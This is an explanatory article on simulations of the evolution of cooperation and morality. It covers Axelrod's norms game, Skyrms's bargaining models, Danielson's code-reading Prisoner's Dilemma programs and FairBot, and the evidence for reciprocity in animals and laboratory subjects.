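Win-stay, lose-shift is weak against a player who always defects. It loses every round, so it keeps switching and cooperates every other round. With Axelrod's payoffs, the defector alternates between 5 points and 1, averaging 3, the same as two win-stay, lose-shift players each average against each other. If defecting against a cooperator earned slightly more than 5, defectors could invade. A more cautious version, which only sometimes returns to cooperation after both players have defected, keeps defectors out but takes longer to recover from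 mistakes.

The 1992 result is easy to reproduce with htpusa's public program *reactive-PD*, which repeats the simulation and draws the same figures, but how general the result is matters more. In *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016) calculated how often finite populations would use each strategy in the long run when 1 percent of moves go wrong. They used a simpler version of the game, in which a player who cooperates gives up some payoff so that the other player gains a larger one.

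When players could respond only to the other's last move and never chose at random, constant defection prevailed about 62 percent of the time. When random choice was allowed and selection was weak, a generous strategy was the most favoured, but only if the cost of cooperating was less than about a quarter of the benefit. Variants of win-stay, lose-shift held the top position until the cost reached about 45 percent of the benefit. The order that Nowak and Sigmund found therefore seems solid when the cost is low, but defection wins at high cost in all the versions that Baek and colleagues studied.

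The timing of moves also matters. *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) reports that when players move in turn instead of simultaneously, two win-stay, lose-shift players can no longer correct a mistake, and they score hardly better together than two copies of tit for tat. Sigmund told *Discover* magazine that he did not want to suggest generous cooperation was "the usual thing".

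### Punishing people who don't punish

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can punish only by withholding cooperation. With many moral rules, though, somebody cheats and bystanders decide whether to do anything about it. Axelrod built a game around that decision in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986).

Twenty players each get four opportunities to cheat in a generation. Cheating earns 3 points and takes 1 point from every other player. Each opportunity has a known probability, drawn at random between 0 and 1, that any given player will see the cheating. Anyone who sees it may punish the cheat, who then loses 9 points, while the punisher loses 2. A strategy has two parts, boldness and vengefulness, each with eight possible levels. A player cheats when the probability of being seen is lower than its boldness, and vengefulness is the probability that it punishes cheating it sees.

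Axelrod follows one player, whom he calls Lee, through a generation. Lee gained 3 points by cheating once and lost 9 when somebody punished him. He lost 36 more because the others cheated 36 times, and another 18 by punishing nine of those cases. His total was −60. Lee would have scored higher if he had left the punishing to others, which is why the norm collapses. At first, players punish often enough that cheating loses points overall, so boldness falls. Punishing also loses points and gains the punisher nothing, so vengefulness falls next. Players can then cheat safely. Axelrod ran the simulation five times, for 100 generations each. By the end, two populations had reached this last stage, two had little boldness and little vengefulness, and one had a partly established norm.

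Axelrod then added what he called a metanorm, a norm of punishing those who fail to punish. His example was a 1930 lynching in Texas, where a man in the crowd said it was a shame and somebody knocked him down with a bottle. In the new version, a player who saw cheating and let it pass risked a 9-point punishment from anyone who noticed. All five runs now ended with high vengefulness and almost no cheating.

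This depends on what Axelrod called a "critical assumption", that each player has a single level of vengefulness governing both the punishment of cheats and the punishment of bystanders who let cheating pass. If the two kinds of punishment could evolve separately, players could do better by no longer punishing bystanders, which would remove the incentive to punish cheats. Axelrod guessed that the two go together in people, since we tend to be angriest at those who tolerate the offences that anger us most, but he had no evidence for this.

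Axelrod's five runs of 100 generations were far too few to show the long-run outcome. For *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, Galan and Izquierdo (2005) rewrote the program and ran it 1,000 times, for up to a million generations each. The norm was almost always in place after 100 generations, as Axelrod had found, but it usually collapsed later. They also point out that mutation can turn any population into any other, so the favourable starting conditions that Axelrod thought necessary make no difference in the long run.

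The norm fails because it deters nearly all cheating that others are likely to see. In a population where everybody punishes, a player who cheats gains 3 points and takes 1 from each of the others, which puts the cheater 4 points ahead of them. If each of the 19 others sees it with probability S, the cheater loses 171S points on average and each punisher loses 2S. The advantage disappears when 4 = 169S, which makes S about 2.4 percent. Players therefore cheat only when almost nobody is likely to see it. But then almost nobody is likely to see a bystander let it pass either, so failing to punish becomes safe. Vengefulness declines, and eventually players gain by cheating again.

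Galan and Izquierdo's other changes produced some odd results. Raising the reward for cheating from 3 to 10 made the norm much more secure, because players then cheated often enough for vengefulness to keep affecting their scores. Reducing the mutation rate to a tenth made the norm collapse sooner. With few mutations, many generations can pass without any cheating, and vengefulness can then drift downwards without affecting anyone's score.

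Galan and Izquierdo also objected to the size of the punishments. In one round a player can gain 3 points by cheating, but can lose up to 3,078 for failing to punish others. When they divided by ten the points that both sides lose when a bystander is punished, the norm collapsed quickly. It also collapsed quickly under a different copying rule, which repeatedly picks two players at random and copies the one with the higher score. Axelrod had no particular reason to prefer his own rule to this one. Galan and Izquierdo don't blame him, since nobody in 1986 had the computing power to discover these problems.

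The result also depends on who is allowed to punish whom. García and Traulsen compare three versions of a related game, in which players can contribute to a common pool, cheat by contributing nothing, or stay out. If only contributors can punish, and they can punish only those who don't contribute, punishment and cooperation flourish. If anybody can punish anybody, cooperation collapses. It recovers if those who stay out can neither punish nor be punished, even though cheats can still punish contributors. Experiments have found that some people punish cooperators, so a modeller can't simply leave that possibility out.

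### Dividing a cake

Skyrms began *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996) with a different problem, in which two players divide a cake of ten slices. Each demands a number of slices without knowing the other's demand. If the demands add up to ten or less, both get what they asked for. Otherwise, neither gets anything. Most people would say each should ask for five. Rational self-interest doesn't explain why, because demanding seven is the best reply to a demand for three, and vice versa.

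Skyrms started from random mixtures of demands and applied the replicator equation. About 62 percent of the starting populations ended with everyone demanding half. Nearly all the rest ended in a mixture of greedy and modest players, most often with the greedy players demanding six slices and the modest ones four.

Such a mixture is stable, although everyone in it does worse than in a population of equal dividers. Suppose two thirds of the players are modest and demand four slices, while one third are greedy and demand six. The modest players always get their four. The greedy players get six when they meet a modest player and nothing when they meet each other, so they also average four. A newcomer who demands five gets it only from the modest players. It would average 3.3 and die out, as a greedy player would among equal dividers.

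Skyrms addressed the other 38 percent by showing that equal division takes over from many more starting points if players are somewhat more likely to meet others with the same strategy. In the extreme case, where players meet only their own kind, those who demand five get five, those who demand four get four, and those who demand six get nothing.

In *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice* (1998), Justin D'Arms, Robert Batterman and Krzysztof Górny questioned why players would tend to meet others of their own kind. Greedy players do best by seeking out modest ones and avoiding each other. If they manage it, players more often meet those unlike themselves, which helps the unequal mixture. Skyrms's explanation works with one kind of correlation and fails with the opposite kind, so it needs evidence about which kind people actually faced, and he had not supplied any.

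Jason Alexander and Skyrms replied in *Bargaining with Neighbors* (1999) with a model that doesn't need to assume a correlation. Players sit on a square grid, and each one bargains with its eight neighbours, then copies whichever neighbour did best. Because neighbours copy one another, clusters of similar players form on their own. Almost every run ended with equal division. When players bargained with strangers from anywhere in the population, unequal mixtures reappeared.

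Greed does badly on the grid because neighbours copy it, and greedy players get nothing from one another. A single player who demands six slices among players who demand four collects 48 from its eight neighbours. They collect only 32 each, so all eight copy it. In the resulting block of nine greedy players, those at the corners do best, but they have only five modest neighbours and collect 30 slices, less than the modest players next to them. In the next generation, the eight imitators go back to demanding four. By contrast, a player in a block of equal dividers collects 40 slices, and still does after its neighbours copy it.

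This is a good reply to the charge that Skyrms merely assumed the correlation. It does not fully meet the demand for evidence, because he and Alexander still had to choose the grid and the rule that players imitate the same people they bargain with. Both choices seem reasonable for a village, but much less so for a market where people learn prices from friends and trade with strangers, or for a society where landlords copy landlords and tenants copy tenants.

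### What it meant for morality to evolve

In all of these models, a behaviour "evolved" if it became common and stayed common until the simulation ended, under a score that the modeller had chosen. In the norms game, a player succeeds by scoring higher than the others, even if everyone is worse off than before. The 1 point that every other player loses when someone cheats therefore counts in the cheat's favour. If Axelrod had selected whole groups by their total score, cheating would have counted against the cheat's group.

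The modeller also decides what to call the result. Skyrms's program has no representation of fairness, only eleven possible demands, from zero to ten, one of which people recognise as fair. The same process also produced the mixture of greedy and modest players, which nobody calls just. Axelrod's metanorm would protect a rule against cheating in exams, but also a rule requiring people to join a lynching, which was his own example. He also simulated two groups, one larger and less easily hurt by punishment. With metanorms, the stronger group could restrain the weaker much more easily than the reverse.

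These programs could show that a behaviour survives under given payoffs, but not whether a high score has anything to do with being good. The later checks show that the results depend heavily on the setup. In *Chaos, cheating and cooperation*, Brembs (1996) reviewed fifteen years of work on the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma and concluded that changing any of the game's many parameters changes the outcome.

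## How did Peter Danielson try to build moral robots?

Danielson's moral robots were short programs that could read each other's code before playing a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The best of them cooperated with others of its kind but exploited programs that cooperated unconditionally. Gauthier, whose theory Danielson was trying to improve, called it a "moral monster".

### Gauthier's argument

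In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier compared two dispositions to show that cooperating can be rational even in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. A plain maximizer always makes the move that earns the most points, which means defecting. A constrained maximizer cooperates with people who are disposed to cooperate and defects against everyone else. If people could see each other's dispositions perfectly, constrained maximizers would earn 3 points from one another, and plain maximizers would never get more than 1.

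Gauthier knew that people can't read each other that well, so he assumed only that they are "translucent". Suppose a share r of the population is constrained. When two constrained maximizers meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability p, and otherwise both defect. When a plain maximizer meets a constrained one, the plain maximizer passes for a cooperator and exploits the other with probability q, and otherwise both defect. With Axelrod's payoffs, the average scores are

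constrained: 1 + 2rp − (1 − r)q

plain: 1 + 4rq

Constrained maximizers do better than plain maximizers when p/q is greater than (1 + 3r)/(2r), where p is the chance that they recognise each other, q is the chance that they fall for a plain maximizer, and r is their share of the population. If they make up half the population, they have to be more than 2.5 times as likely to recognise each other as to fall for a plain maximizer. If they make up a tenth, the figure is 6.5, and it is about 2 even when almost everyone is constrained. So Gauthier's argument works only if constrained maximizers are fairly good judges of character.

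It also has trouble explaining why you would follow through, since once you have convinced me that you will cooperate, you would still do better by defecting. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Steven Kuhn asks why either player should expect the other to carry out an intention when the other would do better by ignoring it. Gauthier answered that if it is rational to acquire a disposition, it is rational to act on it, but a sceptic denies this very claim.

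Danielson's approach avoids this problem because a program runs as written and can't reconsider later. Kuhn finds conditional strategies more convincing as a way to design an agent that will do well against many likely opponents, where the designer chooses the strategy before play begins.

### Four programs

Danielson wrote his agents in PROLOG, a programming language for logical inference. Each agent could read and run its opponent's program before it moved, so no agent could hide its disposition. This made p equal to 1 and q equal to 0 in the formulas above.

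Four of these agents matter most. The unconditional cooperator always cooperates, and the plain maximizer always defects. The conditional cooperator, Gauthier's constrained maximizer written as a program, cooperates if the other player would cooperate in return. Danielson's own proposal, the reciprocal cooperator, cooperates only if the other player would respond to cooperation with cooperation and to defection with defection.

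In *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law*, the legal philosopher Lothar Philipps (1994) used two merchants to explain the difference between conditional and reciprocal cooperation. The conditionally cooperative merchant always sells at a fair price, while the reciprocally cooperative one does so only if the buyer bargains for it.

The table shows each row agent's move and its points, using Axelrod's payoffs.

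| | Against unconditional cooperator | Against plain maximizer | Against conditional cooperator | Against reciprocal cooperator | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unconditional cooperator** | C, 3 | C, 0 | C, 3 | C, 0 | 6 |
| **Plain maximizer** | D, 5 | D, 1 | D, 1 | D, 1 | 8 |
| **Conditional cooperator** | C, 3 | D, 1 | C, 3 | C, 3 | 10 |
| **Reciprocal cooperator** | D, 5 | D, 1 | C, 3 | C, 3 | 12 |

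Both of the responsive programs beat the plain maximizer here, which is the result Danielson wanted. But the conditional cooperator's lead depends on the mix of programs it meets. It scores 2 points less than the plain maximizer does against each unconditional cooperator, and 2 points more against each conditional or reciprocal cooperator. If unconditional cooperators outnumber conditional and reciprocal cooperators combined, the plain maximizer beats the conditional cooperator.

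The reciprocal cooperator doesn't have this weakness. It scores at least as well as both the plain maximizer and the conditional cooperator against each of these four opponents. But its whole advantage over Gauthier's conditional cooperator comes from exploiting unconditional cooperators, so the two score the same in a population without any.

### Is the reciprocal cooperator moral?

The reciprocal cooperator does restrain itself. When it meets another of its kind, it cooperates and gets 3 points, even though it could get 5 by defecting while the other cooperates. Gauthier objected to how it treats players who never threaten anyone.

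Danielson defended reciprocal cooperation with an evolutionary argument. Gauthier's conditional cooperators support unconditional cooperators, which plain maximizers exploit, so Gauthier's agents indirectly sustain the maximizers. Reciprocal cooperators drive out both the unconditional cooperators and the maximizers.

In a small example, a population starts with 60 percent unconditional cooperators, 10 percent plain maximizers and 30 percent conditional cooperators, and each share grows in proportion to its score. The plain maximizers rise to 36 percent before they disappear. About a fifth of the final population still cooperates unconditionally, and if that share later drifts above half, plain maximizers can return. If the population starts with reciprocal cooperators instead of conditional ones, the plain maximizers peak at 14 percent, and after five generations 98 percent of the population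 is reciprocal. Win-stay, lose-shift protects a population in the same way when it exploits unconditional cooperators.

Danielson also gave a chapter of his book to games in which players give up points to get information about their opponents, and this adds to the case. Suppose that a player loses half a point by inspecting an opponent. In a population of conditional cooperators, everyone earns 2.5 points, but an unconditional cooperator, who doesn't inspect anyone, earns 3. Unconditional cooperators therefore spread until there are enough of them for plain maximizers to exploit. Among reciprocal cooperators, however, an unconditional cooperator earns nothing.

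Philipps thought the argument looked acceptable only while the players were abstract. In an example from Gauthier, a farmer kills all the rabbits in his fields so that the foxes will starve. Philipps applied the same reasoning to a state that might get rid of asylum seekers to deprive neo-Nazis of their main target. He did not think Danielson's work was an empty game, because people do argue this way. Jeremy Bentham, for instance, defended usury partly by arguing that usurers shake other people out of their sluggishness, like pikes among carp.

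Philipps also doubted that exploiting the unconditional cooperator is always the more rational choice. Bargaining over every sale takes time. Max Weber believed that American department stores had given capitalism a strong boost by offering goods at a fixed low price, and that they originally did so for religious and moral reasons.

The calculations support Danielson only on the point that exploitation can protect a population. But exploitation harms players who have harmed nobody, and the exploiters gain less than those players lose. A reciprocal cooperator and an unconditional cooperator earn 5 points in total, while two players who cooperate with each other earn 6. Danielson's argument also depends on which programs take part. Philipps described another rule that defects against reciprocal cooperators and cooperates with everyone else. If enough players used it, reciprocal cooperation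 would no longer be an advantage.

### Chicken

Danielson also entered his robots in other games, including Chicken. In the original version, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses face. Swerving counts as cooperating. The worst outcome for both is that neither swerves, so the payoffs are ordered T > R > S > P, with the last two reversed from the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Philipps took an example from the political scientists Michael Taylor and Hugh Ward, in which two Dutch farmers have fields behind the same dike. If a storm is coming and neither reinforces the dike, both lose their land. If one does the work, the dike holds and the other saves time. Each farmer would most like the neighbour to do the work, but would rather do it alone than have nobody do it.

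Reciprocity is much less attractive in this game. Suppose the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0 in the new order. Against a player who always defects, a reciprocal cooperator also defects and gets 0, while an unconditional cooperator gets 1. The best response to unconditional players is to be what Philipps called a bully, who gives way to those who always defect and exploits those who always cooperate. A credible promise, which helps in a Prisoner's Dilemma, works less well in Chicken than a credible threat. Philipps concluded that lawmakers may have more reason to intervene in situations that resemble Chicken.

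Philipps also found a resemblance between the bully and Danielson's agent. One can write a rule as a list of responses, C for cooperate and D for defect, to unconditional cooperators, conditional cooperators, bullies and plain maximizers, in that order. Gauthier's rule is C, C, D, D, and Danielson's is D, C, D, D. Using a procedure like Axelrod's genetic algorithm, Philipps crossed Gauthier's rule with the bully's and produced Danielson's, which differs from Gauthier's only in defecting against unconditional cooperators.

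### When each program waits for the other

The table of scores leaves out a difficulty that arises when two conditional cooperators meet. The first runs the second's program to find out whether it will cooperate. But the second's program begins by running the first's, which runs the second's again, and so on, so neither ever makes a move. Danielson called such pairs "incoherent".

Two reciprocal cooperators face the same deadlock. Philipps added that neither can safely break it by cooperating first, because each exploits players who cooperate no matter what.

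One solution is to fix in advance who responds to whom. Nigel Howard did this in 1971, in what was probably the first systematic study of such strategies. In his scheme, one player chooses a rule for responding to the other's moves, the other player chooses a reply to each possible rule, and further levels can be added in the same way. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium from the third level up. For example, one player copies the other's move, and the other cooperates only with a player who copies, which amounts to reciprocal cooperation.

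But the scheme doesn't determine which player should copy, or how many levels there should be. Philipps counted two possible rules at the bottom level, four at the next, then 16, then 65,536. The scheme also doesn't help when both players use rules from the same level, as two copies of the same program always do.

Danielson instead wrote approximations that could play against themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that his version of the conditional cooperator cooperates with itself and with unconditional cooperators, and defects against plain maximizers. His reciprocal cooperator does better against unconditional cooperators and equally well otherwise. Neither can play against every possible program. Philipps proposed that players who have the same rule and can't reach a decision by following it should cooperate by default. Danielson had already suggested a more limited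 version of this default.

No approximation can be perfect. Suppose a program G always finishes, and cooperates with exactly those programs that cooperate with it. We could write another program, K, that runs G to see how G will move against K, and then does the opposite. G would then either cooperate with a program that defects or defect against one that cooperates, which contradicts the definition of G, so G cannot exist.

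Logicians call this a diagonal argument. It applies to any program that is supposed to predict every opponent correctly, and a reciprocal cooperator has to make such predictions. No single program is therefore *the* reciprocal cooperator. Its many approximations handle different opponents well, and two of them may fail to cooperate with each other even though their designers had the same principle in mind.

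### Comparing code and proving theorems

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz gave game theorists a general way to describe such contests. Each player submits a program that can read the other's code. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different program.

The simplest cooperative example avoids the regress by never running the opponent. It compares its own text with the opponent's, cooperates if they are identical, and otherwise defects. If both players submit this program, both get 3. A player who submits anything else faces a defector and gets at most 1. In 1988, four years before Danielson's book, J. V. Howard used a program that recognises its own copy. Tennenholtz showed that programs of this kind can sustain in a single round roughly all the outcomes that the folk theorem allows in a repeated game, including the unfair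 ones.

But comparing texts is fragile. If I rename one variable in my program, yours will defect against it, even though both programs still do the same thing. If two groups wrote slightly different versions, their programs would defect against each other. A list of approved programs would help, but somebody would have to think of each program beforehand.

In 2014 Mihaly Barasz, Patrick LaVictoire and colleagues found a way for programs with different code to cooperate. Their FairBot searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Two FairBots cooperate with each other because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem, even though the same regress seems to arise, with each needing a proof about the other's search for a proof.

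By Löb's theorem, a formal system that can prove "if statement S has a proof, then S is true" can also prove S itself. Here, S is "both FairBots cooperate". If S has a proof, each FairBot will find it and cooperate, so S will be true. The system can prove this from how the programs work, so it can also prove S. Each FairBot then finds that proof and cooperates. Their code doesn't have to be identical, as long as the system can prove what each program does.

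FairBot is in effect Gauthier's conditional cooperator, and it also cooperates with a program that always cooperates. Barasz and colleagues therefore introduced PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. An unconditional cooperator fails this test, so PrudentBot exploits it. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself. These results match the reciprocal cooperator's row of the table, so the new method solved the regress problem but made no progress on the moral question beyond Gauthier and Danielson's work.

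The diagonal argument still applies. If another program works out FairBot's move and does the opposite, FairBot finds no proof of cooperation and defects, and the other program then cooperates. FairBot has exploited an opponent it was supposed to cooperate with, though it has still made a move. Proof searches also take time, but in 2019 Andrew Critch extended Löb's theorem to programs with limited resources and showed that they too can cooperate in this way.

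These later researchers approached the problem through computer science and logic, not through Gauthier's work. The connection with Danielson is easy to miss even in a reference work. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes his agents in detail and mentions Critch's work, but its bibliography lists neither Tennenholtz's paper nor the one by Barasz and colleagues.

### From programs to surveys

Danielson's book mostly compared cooperators with amoral rivals. Ten years later, *Competition among cooperators* (Danielson, 2002) studied what happens when different kinds of reciprocators compete with one another. It started from experiments in which people bargained or contributed to a common fund. The economist David Levine had argued that neither selfishness nor simple altruism explains how people behave in these experiments, because they also respond to how altruistic they think the other person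 is.

Rajiv Sethi and E. Somanathan had shown that many such reciprocal preferences can survive evolution. They suspected that fewer would survive if the preferences had to compete with each other. Danielson tested this with evolutionary simulations in which agents with different reciprocal preferences played several games. He confirmed that the best cooperative outcomes require reciprocity, but found that reciprocity alone does not guarantee them.

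In some cases agents raced to the "moral high ground", and in others their preferences changed in unstable cycles. When Danielson programmed the mechanisms of reciprocity explicitly, hierarchies formed in which some cooperators exploited others, whereas in the 1992 table reciprocal cooperators exploited only unconditional ones. Danielson now expected interactions that evolve around reciprocity to be complex, less than optimal and hard to change, a much less encouraging prospect than a robot that wins by being moral.

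By then Danielson was also moving away from simulation. His *Curriculum Vitae* (2016) records that he became director of the Centre for Applied Ethics at the University of British Columbia in 2002. There he worked with the Norms Evolving in Response to Dilemmas (NERD) group, which built a web platform to survey people's moral views. In 2006 he gave a paper titled "From Artificial Morality to NERD" at an artificial life conference.

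The group's early surveys dealt with human health and salmon genomics. Later ones covered animal research and the use of robots in war and peace. In 2015, Danielson published experiments on how people judge robot drivers. He also developed N-Reasons, a platform that collected people's reasons along with their decisions. In a 2011 book on machine ethics, he described it as a "computer mediated ethics machine".

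## Did the findings hold for real animals and people?

Part of the theory holds for people. In laboratory experiments, they cooperate more when a repeated game is likely to continue, and many play tit for tat or grim trigger. Biologists have also found many animals that return favours. But attempts to show that a particular animal or group of soldiers was playing Axelrod's game have mostly failed, because nobody could measure the payoffs or rule out other explanations.

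### Fish and mirrors

When a predator approaches a shoal of small fish, one or two of them often leave and swim cautiously towards it. They take a risk, and the whole shoal can benefit from what they learn. A pair usually gets closer than a single fish does. In 1987 the biologist Manfred Milinski tested whether pairs of sticklebacks treat these visits as an iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which swimming on counts as cooperating and hanging back as defecting.

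Milinski used a mirror to simulate a partner for each stickleback as it approached a live predator. He placed the mirror so that the reflection either kept up with the fish or fell behind. The fish kept advancing in the first case and stopped in the second. Milinski concluded that sticklebacks use tit for tat or something like it. Lee Dugatkin got almost the same result with guppies a year later.

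The difficulty is showing that the fish face a Prisoner's Dilemma at all. Dugatkin and Alfieri wrote out the payoffs, with B for the benefit of an inspection, which both fish receive, and C for its cost, which the fish share equally if both inspect. The table gives one fish's payoffs for three made-up pairs of B and C.

| | Both inspect | Inspect alone | Hang back while the other inspects | Neither inspects | Game |
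|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B = 3, C = 4 | 1 | −1 | 3 | 0 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| B = 5, C = 4 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 0 | Chicken |
| B = 1, C = 4 | −1 | −3 | 1 | 0 | Neither should go |

The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma only if C is greater than B and B is greater than half of C. To check this, a biologist would have to measure B and C in terms of survival and offspring. In *Simulation Models of the Evolution of Cooperation as Proofs of Logical Possibilities*, the philosopher Eckhart Arnold (2013) points out that this is hard even in simpler cases. Apes benefit from having lice picked off their backs, but nobody knows how many more offspring they have as a result.

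Milinski's result has another explanation. A fish beside a companion is less likely to be eaten, so it may swim on when it has company and stop when it does not, without rewarding or punishing the other fish. The mirror experiment cannot distinguish this from tit for tat. Arnold reports that Milinski and Geoffrey Parker concluded in 1997, after ten years of debate, that the data could not settle whether the behaviour was cooperative. A later study, *Guppies in large groups cooperate more frequently in an experimental test*, treats inspection as a volunteer's dilemma, in which one inspector is enough to benefit everyone. In that game, each fish should inspect less in a larger group, but the guppies inspected more.

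Dugatkin reviewed the wider evidence in his 1997 book on animal cooperation and listed more than two dozen variants of the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma. Arnold's *How Models Fail* (2015) reports that Dugatkin found no animal to which any of them could be successfully applied. In 1998, Dugatkin and Hudson Reeve wrote that much of the theory might be "mathematically intriguing but biologically meaningless".

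### Partners who can leave

In *Why Is Reciprocity So Rare in Social Animals?* (2003), Hammerstein argued that there was a more basic problem than missing measurements. In a repeated game, the two players must stay together until chance ends the game, as if held by "magic glue", but most animals can leave. A driver who returns to the same petrol station every week is not in a repeated game with it either, because the driver can switch if another station is cheaper.

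Hammerstein's main example is the black hamlet, a fish that produces both eggs and sperm. Eggs are scarce, and mating partners take turns releasing a small parcel of them for the other to fertilise. The biologist Eric Fischer had interpreted this as tit for tat. But if two hamlets could not leave each other, neither would have much reason to cheat, since both need their eggs fertilised before nightfall. A hamlet is tempted to fertilise its partner's eggs and then leave to find another.

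Parcelling limits what a cheat can gain this way. Hammerstein compares it to a drug deal in which the buyer pays for the heroin one portion at a time, so that neither side can run off with much. He and James Friedman used Fischer's data to model the choice and found no incentive to cheat, because after each exchange the current partner still has enough eggs to be worth staying with, given the time it takes to find another.

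This is a good objection to the standard model, but simulations can include the option to leave. The philosopher Rudolf Schüßler wrote one in which players could leave their partner at any time, and cooperation survived. Cooperators tended to stay together, so a player who cheated and left had to find its next partner mostly among other cheats.

Hammerstein also argued that the standard models ignore how animals learn. In 1995 Kevin Clements and David Stephens had blue jays play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma for food. Defecting brought food at once, while cooperating brought it slightly later, and the jays did not learn to keep cooperating. Stephens and colleagues then let the food collect in a transparent box, where the birds could see it but not reach it until later. With both rewards delayed, the jays learned to keep cooperating. Hammerstein concluded that reciprocity should be easiest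 when the return comes quickly, as when impalas take turns removing each other's ticks.

Vampire bats seemed to be an exception. They risk starving after two nights without blood, and Gerald Wilkinson had found that bats were more likely to feed a hungry bat that had previously fed them. But he had not tested whether a bat that was refused blood would later refuse in return. Hammerstein suggested that some bats might simply like each other's smell.

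### What biologists have found since

By 2014, when Carter published *The reciprocity controversy*, most reviews agreed with Hammerstein that reciprocity was absent or very rare outside humans. Carter traced part of the dispute to definitions. *Apes reciprocate food positively and negatively* uses a broad definition and cites evidence of reciprocal exchange in more than 160 species, but that figure includes animals that help anyone after receiving help from someone, which is not tit for tat.

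Experiments with Norway rats come closer to the test Hammerstein wanted. In *Norway rats recruit cooperation partners based on previous receipt of help*, rats worked sooner and more often with partners that had freed them from a tube and then cooperated with them than with partners that had done neither. Earlier experiments found that rats also give more help to cooperative partners in an iterated Prisoner's Dilemma.

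Reciprocity can also take much longer than Hammerstein expected. In *A cryptic role for reciprocal helping in a cooperatively breeding bird*, Earl, Carter and colleagues (2025) followed superb starlings in Kenya through 40 breeding seasons. Starlings help to feed and defend other birds' chicks, and many switch between breeding and helping during their lives. Of 528 pairs in which one bird could have returned the other's help, 142 reciprocated, after an average of 272 days. These pairs helped at about 2.7 times the rate of other pairs, after allowing for kinship.

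This is strong evidence that starlings help each other, but weaker evidence that they do so because they have received help or may receive it later. Starlings survive better in larger groups, so a helper may benefit just by keeping its neighbours alive. But group size cannot explain why starlings prefer particular unrelated partners. To find out whether starlings respond to a refusal, someone would have to prevent a bird from helping and watch what its partner did next.

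Biologists have meanwhile moved towards models of particular relationships. *Levels of cooperation increase during interactions with iterated decision-making* (Pessina, Johnstone and colleagues, 2026) studies cleaner fish, which eat parasites off larger fish but can cheat by biting off mucus. Most models allow only one decision per interaction, but a cleaner chooses many times during one visit whether to cheat, and the larger fish can leave at any point.

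Animals can return favours without foreseeing any benefit. *The role of future planning, patience, and risk tolerance for prospective reciprocity* (2026) distinguishes returning past help, which is widespread across species, from helping in the expectation of a return, which researchers have documented only in humans. Axelrod's simulations require only the first kind, because tit for tat depends only on the other player's last move and spreads through selection.

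### Truces in the trenches

Axelrod's best-known historical case came from the First World War. On parts of the Western Front, soldiers avoided shooting to kill, against their orders, hoping the enemy would do the same. Axelrod took the facts from a 1980 history by Tony Ashworth and interpreted the situation as an iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side could return the other's restraint or retaliate.

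Arnold objects that Ashworth had already explained the truces in more detail. Soldiers wanted to survive and felt some sympathy for the men opposite. Both sides ate breakfast at similar times, when nobody would be shooting anyway. A truce could also begin at Christmas or during bad weather. Most importantly, truces did not develop where elite troops held the line.

Axelrod's model can include these causes only as part of the payoffs, which nobody can determine. One could assume that elite soldiers had different payoffs because they valued bravery above survival, but it is just as easy to guess, without any model, that they would obey their orders.

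Arnold adds that truces prevailed in only about a third of cases, whereas cooperation usually won in Axelrod's simulations. This objection is weaker because constant defection is also an equilibrium of the repeated game. But a theory that allows both outcomes does not explain why only some sectors had truces.

Axelrod and Ashworth may have been explaining different things. For example, one explanation of why a gazelle leaps into the air is that it shows a predator that the gazelle is fit. Another is that the habit evolved because it makes a chase less likely, and the two can both be true. Arnold accepts this distinction but argues that Axelrod's more general explanation needs evidence too, and that nobody has shown that the soldiers' situation had the structure of Axelrod's game.

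### People in the laboratory

Experimenters can avoid the measurement problem by setting the payoffs themselves. They pay people according to a table and let a random draw decide after each round whether the game continues. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) combined data from 15 papers, covering 2,415 people and more than 157,000 choices.

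The earliest experiments were discouraging. In 1978 Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan raised the probability of another round, w, from 0.105 to 0.895, and cooperation in the first round rose only from 19 to 36 percent. But each subject played only one repeated game under each condition. In later experiments, people played many repeated games with changing partners. Dal Bó and Fréchette used data from these later experiments to estimate how often people would cooperate in the first round with the 1978 payoffs.

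| | w = 0.105 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.895 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First repeated game | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| Seventh | 30% | 49% | 69% |
| Fifteenth | 20% | 50% | 81% |

Beginners cooperate about half the time and pay little attention to w, the probability of another round. With experience, they learn to defect when the game will probably end soon and to cooperate when it will probably go on.

The theory does less well at predicting how much people cooperate. By the seventh game, 14 percent of people cooperated in the first round when cooperation could not be an equilibrium. When it could be, 49 percent cooperated, so about half still defected.

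One reason is the risk of cooperating with a defector. In two experiments with w at 0.875, the temptation to defect was fairly similar, but the loss from being exploited was about ten times larger in one. About a third of people cooperated when the loss was large, and 86 percent did when it was small.

Dal Bó and Fréchette capture this risk by supposing that the other player will use either grim trigger or constant defection. They calculate how likely the other player must be to use grim trigger before it is worth using it yourself. With Axelrod's payoffs, this probability is 1/2 when w is 0.6 and only 1/17 when w is 0.9. The second figure equals the share of tit for tat needed to take over from defectors in the ten-round evolutionary example, because the calculation is the same. In the experiments, cooperation was high only when the required probability was low.

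People also adjust to the players they meet. They were 12 percentage points more likely to begin a game by cooperating if their previous partner, usually a different person, had done so. The initial mix of players therefore matters, as it did in the simulations, even though people change their strategies by learning rather than through reproduction.

A tournament can show which strategies score well, but not which ones people use. Dal Bó and Fréchette asked people to specify their strategies in full, in an experiment they circulated in 2015 and published in 2019. The table gives the results for one set of payoffs, which made defection quite tempting.

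| w | Always defect | Grim trigger | Tit for tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 53% | 6% | 5% |
| 0.75 | 47% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 17% | 39% |
| 0.95 | 22% | 6% | 25% |

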